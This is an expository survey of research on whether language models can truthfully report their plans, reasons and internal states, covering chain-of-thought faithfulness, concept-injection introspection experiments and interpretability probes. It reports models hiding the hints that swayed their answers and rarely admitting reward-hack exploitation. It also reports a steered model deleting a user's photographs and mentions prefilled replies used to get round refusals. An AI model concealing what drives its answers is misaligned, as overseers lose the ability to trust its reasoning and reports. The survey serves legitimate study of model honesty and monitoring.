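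A BDI program stores beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are what it treats as true, its desires are states it could try to bring about (some of which may conflict), and its intentions are the goals it has committed to, each with a plan. On each pass through its loop, the program updates its beliefs, looks for a desire it could act on, picks a plan whose conditions hold, carries out one step, and checks whether to keep each intention.

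Suppose a delivery robot's intention store contains two items:

1. Deliver Ana's parcel to room 12. Plan: go to the lift, ride to floor 2, go to room 12, hand over the parcel. Current step: go to the lift.
2. Recharge before 18:00. Plan: not yet chosen.

Now the lift breaks down, and the robot knows no other way up. What it does next depends on its rule for dropping intentions. A robot with what Rao and Georgeff called *blind* commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has carried it out, so it waits at the lift. A *single-minded* robot also drops an intention that it believes it can't achieve. An *open-minded* robot does this too, and also drops an intention when it no longer has the goal, for instance because Ana has cancelled her request.

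A single-minded robot can truthfully report that it was going to the lift to deliver a parcel, and that it has dropped the delivery because it believes the lift is broken. If a programmer deletes the delivery from the store, both the robot's answer and its movements change. The robot can still be wrong about the lift. It also can't describe every movement in advance, because it chooses some plans only as it goes, and it can't explain why the designer gave it this delivery plan rather than another.

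Agents built on language models often keep a written task list, which looks much the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the surrounding program that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the work. The harness can put the list back into the prompt at every step, and the model can read the list out when a user asks about the plan.

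But a BDI program executes the items in its store, while a task list is only one of the texts that influence what the model writes next. The model can skip an item, do something that isn't on the list, or tick off work it hasn't finished. A developer can make the list a more reliable record of what the agent has done, for example by having the harness tick off "fix the login page" only when the tests for that page pass. The list still contains only the intentions that the model wrote down.

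### A reply the model did not choose

Models settle some things before they write them. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude wrote rhyming verse, it chose the last word of a line before writing the words leading up to it. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same few topics far more often than the base version did, so it had largely settled on a topic before its first word.

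Lindsey tested whether a model can report what it had been about to say. He showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it in reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

In another version of the test, Lindsey also added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations as it processed the sentence, before the inserted reply. He got this pattern by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. With the pattern added, the model's answers described the word as unintended less often, and sometimes described it as intentional.

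Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The matching pattern reduced the denials more than a pattern for an unrelated word did, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. Adding the pattern after the inserted reply, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the test, showed the largest reduction.

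The visible text was identical in both versions, so the model's answer must depend partly on its activations from before the reply. It is less clear that those activations held an intention. A pattern for "bread" might only make the word seem relevant to the sentence, and so a plausible one for the model to have had in mind. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from the model working out afresh what it would have said to the model using a stored prediction of its own output. The simplest mechanism he suggests is a circuit that checks how well the reply fits the earlier activations. Such a circuit would also help a model detect when users have written part of its reply to get round its refusals.

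The haggis experiment by G. and Lindsey suggests when such a check happens. In a reversed version, Llama chose its own topic and correctly reported that nobody had written the start of its answer. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the open question with that of a question about a specific topic, such as haggis, and Llama reported that someone had interfered. The replacement produced this false report for all eight topics, though not at every point where they tried it. In general, it could change the verdict even after the answer was complete, so Llama seems to make the comparison when someone asks, without keeping a running record of what it meant. But because the researchers replaced the representation of a question, Llama may have been checking whether its answer fitted the request rather than a plan of its own.

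The Claude model was wrong to accept "bread", because Lindsey had chosen the word. The experiment therefore shows that the report depends on an internal state and that someone who can change that state can make the report false. After accepting the word, the model invented a reason why it had come to mind, but the reason was so odd that the model backed away from it.

### Causes missing from written reasoning

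Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not include everything that caused the answer. To test this, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in under 2 per cent of cases.

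Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so reasoning models do not always have low rates. The rates depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. They also depended on the classification method, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

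Where a reader looks for an acknowledgement matters even more. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its working but not in the answer it gave the user. It acknowledged the hint only in the answer in 0.5 per cent and in neither place in 11.8 per cent. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and suppress it in their answers. That may be so, but a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. A model can also mention a hint without admitting its effect, for example by writing that it will ignore an expert's advice and then following it.

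Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. A network's computation is too large to fit into a few paragraphs, so any account of it leaves things out. When they allowed more computation for answering, models mentioned the hints far more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it. For example, a hint towards C might lead a model to write a sound-looking argument for C, which then produces the answer. The account still fails as self-knowledge, because someone who asks why the model chose C would not learn about the hint.

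Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers edited scenarios in which a model could halt a deployment. When they raised a probability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92 to 97 per cent of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30 per cent of cases. These rationales weren't necessarily false, because a factor can count towards a decision without changing it, but readers would probably have overestimated how much the increase mattered. Nearly all the rationales also appealed to expected value, which was too general to help predict which edits would change a decision.

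Some reasons are easy to check because they name something that is missing. Suppose a model picks one job candidate and explains that the other has no experience of managing people. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a test in which the tester adds the missing experience to the rejected candidate's profile and asks again. If the choice doesn't change, the stated reason wasn't enough to decide it. If it does change, the tester should also try adding another strength that the model didn't mention, because any improvement might have changed the choice.

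A tester can also ask the model itself to edit a text so that its decision about the text would change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at this. Prompts that used a rationale to guide the edits made them smaller and closer to the reasons people gave, but less likely to change the model's decision. An explanation that sounds more human can therefore be less accurate about what drives the model's decision.

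### The sum and the stockings

A model sometimes explains its answer with a complete description of a process it didn't use. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

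This can happen because the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but had to develop its own way of doing them inside the network. Nothing in training made the explanation depend on the calculation. The model gave its explanation after answering. If it had written out the school method first, those steps could have been part of how it reached 95.

People do something similar. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices much as an onlooker would, using common ideas about why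 people choose things. But people sometimes get their reasons right, and researchers can check by comparing the reasons people give with the choices they make.

### Models that can state what they weigh

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made that comparison for language models by giving them reasons that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, is shopping for a flat. Every option has five attributes, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of them. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

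Score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of attribute i, put on a common scale, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. Suppose, in an invented case with only two attributes, that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A flat that rates 0.5 for height and 0.9 for area scores 40 − 36 = 4, while one that rates 0.7 and 0.2 scores 56 − 8 = 48, so he chooses the second flat, which has higher ceilings and less floor area.

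The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never stated the weights. They then had the models make new choices and worked backwards to the weights that best explained them, using a standard formula in which a larger difference in score makes a choice more likely:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = Σ βᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

In the formula, aᵢ and bᵢ are the attributes of the two options, and βᵢ are the estimated weights. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so both models had learned the preferences well.

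In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice that it could read back:

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

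The first row is a control for common sense. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to dislike them as to like them, so the original models could hardly guess his weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

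Training on reports also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models used common sense to choose for the new characters and could have used it to produce the reports too. The training may have taught them to put sensible guesses into numbers. Asking a different model to estimate the same weights would help settle this.

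Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge another explanation even for the result with random weights. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught the model to choose flats with high ceilings and to report that ceilings matter. The report would then be accurate without depending on the preference that drives the choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this *causal bypassing* and point out that it affects many tests of introspection. They knew of only one experiment that effectively excluded it, in which Lindsey asked models to detect concepts he had injected.

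### Looking for a shared cause

In a test published in October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network for a link between a model's choice and its report of that choice. They call a report *faithful* if it matches what the model does and *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes, and they reserve "introspection" for reports that are both. If the same parts of a network produce both the choice and the report, that is evidence of grounding.

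They first repeated the experiment with the random weights on open models from the Qwen3 family. They trained *adapters*, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The 32-billion-weight model learned to follow the intended preferences long before it could report them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although they had not trained the model to report anything.

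The preferences had moved in between. When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, the later version responded five or six layers earlier in the network. In a smaller model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave much more accurate reports than training all of them, and training only late layers didn't work. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for its existing verbalization machinery to use.

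For the main test, they took the versions from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and gave each a further small adapter for one new character, with the same data. After discarding unclear cases, they had 32 pairs. Both models in each pair chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. The researchers then turned each new adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and estimated how much every component contributed to the model's output, once while it was choosing and once while it was reporting. This gave two lists of scores, *d* for deciding and *r* for reporting, which they compared by *cosine similarity*:

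Similarity = Σ dᵢrᵢ / (√Σdᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

Suppose an adapter has three components, which score 4, 1 and 0 for deciding. If they score 3, 2 and 0 for reporting, the cosine similarity is 14 / (√17 × √13), or about 0.94. If they instead score 0, 1 and 4 for reporting, the similarity is 1/17, or about 0.06, because the model relies mainly on the first component for deciding and the third for reporting.

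The accurate reporters' average similarity was higher by 0.26, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 was the most important for both tasks in the accurate models, while in the inaccurate ones it was layer 38 for reporting and layer 49 for deciding. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and had the model do the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This test is better evidence than the similarity scores alone because it changes the network and measures the effect.

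The measure doesn't use the content of a report, so it could in principle work on a report written in a code that nobody can read. But developers can't yet use it to decide whether to believe a particular model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues accept that a low score is not strong evidence against a report, but they treat a high score as sufficient evidence that a report is faithful. That seems too strong outside their experiment, since a model trained to conceal a preference might read it from the same components and then state the opposite.

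The comparison is also confounded, because every accurate model came from the step-3,000 version and every inaccurate one from the step-1,000 version. The similarity may therefore partly reflect other differences between the two versions. Across 100 characters within the step-1,000 version alone, similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.20, with an interval that barely excluded zero).

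The researchers could not have calculated a similarity without examples of the model making the decision it was reporting on. A developer who wants to check a report about a goal the model has never acted on would first have to find a situation in which the model acts on it.

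## Reporting its own internal states

A tester can check a report about a preference by watching what the model chooses, but a report about what is happening inside the model at that moment is harder to check. If a chatbot writes that it keeps thinking about the sea, nobody knows which pattern of activations would make that true. In 2025 Lindsey addressed this by adding a known pattern to a running model and asking whether it noticed anything. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the procedure to neurosurgery. Some Claude models detected the pattern some of the time. Other groups have repeated the experiment on models with downloadable weights, and they disagree about whether a correct answer counts as introspection.

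### Concept injection

Lindsey calls the method *concept injection*. He calculated the pattern for a word such as "bread" in the same way as in his experiment with replaced replies. If a stands for the activations recorded for a word, the pattern is:

v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

While the model processes a different prompt, the tester adds this pattern to its activations, h, at one layer. The strength, α, controls how much of the pattern goes in:

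h′ = h + αv

Suppose the layer has only three activations. If they are (5, 1, 2) for "bread" and (2, 1, 3) on average for other words, then v is (3, 0, −1). If they are (1, 4, 2) at some point later in the conversation, adding v at strength 2 makes them (7, 4, 0). The prompt's text stays the same, so the model can't learn of the change by reading the prompt.

In that prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. He added the pattern from just before this question until the end of the answer. He tested 50 words this way. To count false alarms, he also ran the prompt 100 times without adding a pattern.

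Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. The order matters because the added pattern also makes a model more likely to write about bread. If the model writes the word first, it can read it and infer that a thought was injected. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported the injection.

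### Four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows *introspective awareness* when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails here.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that says it is a neural network because its developer trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
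- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the network and doesn't pass through words the model has already written. The reports about temperature that Comșa and Shanahan accepted would fail this one.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the state as a state of its own before it reports it.

The last criterion excludes a case that meets the other three. Suppose a tester stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" simply because of that tendency. The sentence is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not recognize anything about itself.

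Concept injection tests grounding directly, because the tester changes the state and sees whether the report changes. The rule about order protects internality. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for a metacognitive representation is indirect. A tendency to write "bread" doesn't by itself make the model say "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought, so the model seems to need some further step. Lindsey allows that this step may capture very little of the thought, perhaps only that it was unusual.

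### How often it worked

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3 per cent. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

When the pattern was too weak, the model usually failed to detect it. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the response, and a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the concept appeared in the model's denial: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

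To test whether the added patterns simply made the model say "yes" more often, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" did not rise. Lindsey also tested whether the model might claim to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

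The explanation of the set-up matters a good deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. He writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and warns that even a successful report can contain invented details. For example, Opus 4.1 called one injected thought "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment can confirm.

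### A default "no" and how training produces it

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights, and used 500 concepts.

Macar and colleagues found a circuit with two stages. Soon after the layer where the pattern goes in, some features, which they call *evidence carriers*, respond to the disturbance. These features suppress *gate* features later in the network, which otherwise promote the answer "No". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. The circuit resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that produces "I don't know" unless a familiar name suppresses it. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

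A simpler explanation would be that some concept patterns happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". A single direction does explain a substantial part of the variation between concepts, but it can't be the whole mechanism. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concept patterns, A − B, and then the opposite, B − A. If only one direction mattered, at most one of the two could lead to a "yes", but both did in 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts.

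The circuit comes from the later stages of training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. To find which stage changes this, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, it still couldn't distinguish trials with a thought from trials without one. It began to do so after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), in which the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one.

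A model's ability to detect disturbances in its own internal states seems to come from training that compares better answers with worse ones. Macar and colleagues further trained the fine-tuned OLMo model in several ways and subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. DPO, which uses such comparisons, gave a difference of +14.4 percentage points. Training on the better answers alone gave −13.5, which means the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there was none than when there was one. Removing any one subject area from the DPO data made little difference, so the ability doesn't depend on examples about introspection. Reluctance to say "yes" can't explain the improvement, because it would have lowered both rates together. It is still unclear why learning to prefer better answers would teach a model to detect disturbances.

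### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on the largest open versions of Qwen and Llama. They counted detection and correct naming separately:

| Model | Detects a thought | Detects it and names it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Not given | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
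| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B at low strength (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, left out incoherent answers and reported each figure from the layer that gave the best result. Qwen's 53.9 per cent and Claude's 20 per cent also measure different things, because Lindsey counted only trials in which the model also named the concept.

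Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and three quarters of those answers were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", though it gave it less often. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models could partly identify the concept, their mistakes should instead be near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model detects that something is odd and then guesses what it is.

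The correct answers need a different explanation. One is that the injected pattern stays on while the model writes, pushing it towards the right word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, correct naming fell sharply, but detection did not. Correct names also came later in an answer than wrong ones, as expected if the push takes time to work.

They also separated detecting an injected concept from naming it by giving the model a hint. The conversation normally includes an "Ok." from the model before the question, and they replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread." In Qwen, the hint raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When nothing was injected, the hint never caused the model to report an injection.

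Content-agnostic detection still meets Lindsey's definition, which requires only that the model recognize some property of its state. It would be much less useful, though, because a developer who asks a model about a hidden goal needs to know what the goal is, not just that something seems unusual.

Even the detection is less certain than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about as often when asked whether *another* model had received a thought as when asked about itself. At one of the layers where its reports about itself stood out, in 29 per cent of trials it also reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it answered "yes" when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its rate of "yes" answers about its own thoughts was higher than any of these, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains. *Introspection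 or entropy?* tests whether injection also raises the probability of "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

### An unusual state or an injected one

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests privileged access, because the text contains no sign of the added pattern. But they argue that these experiments leave out *second-order computation*, a more basic requirement for introspection in the strong sense. It means that the report comes from a representation about another of the model's representations.

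Language models can be compared to reflective programs like Smith's, which can read a description of their own state as well as use that state. A language model always uses its activations, but it may not also represent them in this way. An accurate report can't settle whether it does, because someone could write a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would often be right, and for a reason inside the system, but it would not monitor the state as such.

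Some earlier tests did not even establish privileged access. One was the test in which a classifier that saw only names such as "France" and "Rome" did as well as the model. In another, Ji-An and colleagues computed a label from a model's activations for each of a set of sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". After seeing some labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences well above chance. But the labels largely matched whether the action was wrong, which any reader can judge. Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before computing the new ones. The new labels still reflected a definite property of the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning, and the model was barely more accurate than if it had always given the most common label.

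One test of concept injection adds a condition called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it, but the activations are left unchanged. A model that tracks injections should answer that nothing was injected, while one that tracks anything out of the ordinary should answer as it does on injection trials.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified the gaslight trials as injections when the only choices were an injection or nothing. When Singh and colleagues added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed when it had three choices.

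Defenders of introspection can reply that a prompt about an obsession with bread does change the activations, so a model that reports an intrusive thought about bread is right about its state but wrong about the source. Singh and colleagues concede that these are separate skills, and that a genuine monitor might identify what its states contain without identifying where they came from. They also accept that developers could probably train models to distinguish the effects of a prompt from those of an intervention on their activations. But they argue that success in the original test doesn't show that a model tracks such interventions, and their results support this for the models they tried.

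Another reply comes from the work on circuits. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate second-order process inside the network, and they cite Macar and colleagues as a first step. The evidence carriers and gates are a mechanism that responds to the model's own state and controls what it reports, but a sceptic can call them an elaborate version of the rule about the size of the activations. Neither side has said precisely what distinguishes a circuit that represents a state from one that merely reacts to it, and measuring more detection rates won't settle the question.

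### What a probe can read and a model can't say

Two papers from November 2026 compare a model's reports with what a simple classifier, or probe, can read from its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which. Since the model has to pick a sentence, a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help. Chance is 11.1 per cent:

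| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The disturbance was about four times as large as a typical activation pattern and left an obvious trace. Even before the network was trained, a probe could find the right sentence 37.2 per cent of the time. The base model's 89.6 per cent accuracy is therefore less impressive than it looks, since the model may only have learned to read out a signal that was easy to detect. Accuracy also depended on the layer, and was 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues injected the pattern a few layers later.

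This base model could locate a disturbance without the later training that Macar and colleagues found necessary for a reliable "yes" or "no" answer. Both results can hold because a model that must choose one of nine sentences doesn't have to decide whether there was a disturbance.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, studied a direction in the activations of open models that affects what they do. Earlier researchers had found this direction, which separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. Ferrara added it while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed and, if so, what.

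An added pattern also changes what the model writes, so the model could infer its state from its own strange words. To test this, Ferrara showed the model the same altered text with the pattern removed. At the highest dose and with one wording, Llama 3.1 8B named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the pattern present and in 3 of the same 120 with only the text, so the pattern itself contributed almost nothing.

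Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. In its original form, it always reported that nothing had changed. Yet when it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain pattern and 16 to 29 per cent with a sadness pattern. A probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the model began its report. Even when the pattern stayed on during the question and answer, the model named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials at the usual dose.

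"Pain" may be the wrong name for this pattern, but that doesn't explain why Qwen detected no change. When models completed the words "I feel" under the pattern's influence, they wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" and never mentioned physical pain, so a model might reasonably not pick "pain" from a list. But the list also included a non-emotional push, and a separate question asked whether anything at all had changed.

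The models can learn to make such reports. After training on 80 tasks, the smaller models in Ferrara's study named the injected state correctly on every held-out task. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to report a pattern present for only a single token. Before training, the model had detected the pattern 1.2 per cent of the time. The skill seems to be narrow. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100 per cent accuracy and name them with 84 per cent accuracy, but found little transfer to other tasks that require it to model itself. Training on detection alone also did little to improve naming.

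### Changing a state on purpose

A system that can observe its own states might also be able to control them. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them *not* to think about it, though in both cases more strongly than normal. But the models got the word they had to represent from the instruction itself.

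In September 2026 Aoki and colleagues removed that clue by borrowing a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which a person in a scanner tries to enlarge a circle without knowing which feature of their brain activity controls its size. Aoki and colleagues had a model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and gave it a score out of 100 each time, telling it only to raise the score. A probe computed the score from the model's activations, for instance from how strongly they represented the sentence as positive, so nobody could tell from the conversation what the score measured.

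Aoki and colleagues tested four open models, the largest with 70 billion weights. In one set of runs the score rewarded positive activations, in another it rewarded negative ones, and in a third it was random. With neutral sentences, activations at the middle layer became more positive in all three, so without the comparison this drift would have looked like control. The rewarded direction made a statistically significant difference in 45 of 120 combinations of model, data, layer and measure. The effects were small and came disproportionately from one model, Qwen3-8B. Aoki and colleagues point out that failure here doesn't prove models lack the ability, and a fixed sentence may leave them little room to vary their activations.

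### Trained denials

Developers often train chatbots to deny having thoughts or feelings, and such a denial could hide a correct report. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of this in trials where Qwen and Llama answered "no". In the middle layers, the injection often raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 compared with runs without an injection. The last layers then brought it back down.

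Macar and colleagues deleted the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals. At low strength, this raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and detection with correct naming from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent, but they would have risen about as much as detections if the model had merely become more likely to claim an inner life. In a separate experiment, training one small set of added numbers raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Low detection rates may therefore understate what a model could report.

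Removing a model's trained claim that an AI has no feelings doesn't always help. Ferrara also tested Qwen models with an adapter that does this. Their answers shifted towards "a non-emotional push" even when nothing had been added, and the models still did not name the pain. The conflict with the Gemma results may arise because detecting an oddity after a prompt that warns of one is a different task from naming an emotion.

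Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), published on 4 December, is the broadest replication so far. It repeats the existing experiments on a wide range of models, examines how accurate answers relate to the denials that models give because they identify as AI systems, and tests how much can be explained without introspection. Shiller finds the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these complications generally undermine the case for introspection, though it is too early for a definite verdict.

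That conclusion rests partly on Shiller's assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection. On that assumption, we should prefer an ordinary explanation as long as it covers most of the data. Someone impressed by the circuit that preference training builds in Gemma might think introspection more likely to begin with, and so read the same mixed results more favourably.

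### Open models and closed ones

Anyone with enough computing power can run all of these experiments on a model with downloadable weights. With OLMo, they can also test copies from different stages of training, which is how researchers found out when the abilities appear. With a closed model, an outsider can change only the prompt and read only the answer. They could give Claude the gaslight prompt and count how often it claims to have an injected thought, but they couldn't inject a real one for comparison, so Singh and colleagues had to use other models.

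The best results therefore come from models that only Anthropic can test in this way, and the strongest of those, Opus 4.1, was well behind the leading models by December 2026. Shiller argues that since ordinary explanations can account for similar results in open models, researchers with special access must now show that theirs are different. They could do this with existing experiments. A developer could stop the injection before the model answers and see whether it still names the concept, check whether its wrong guesses are close to the concept or just a stock answer such as "apple", and offer it the choice between an altered prompt and altered activations.
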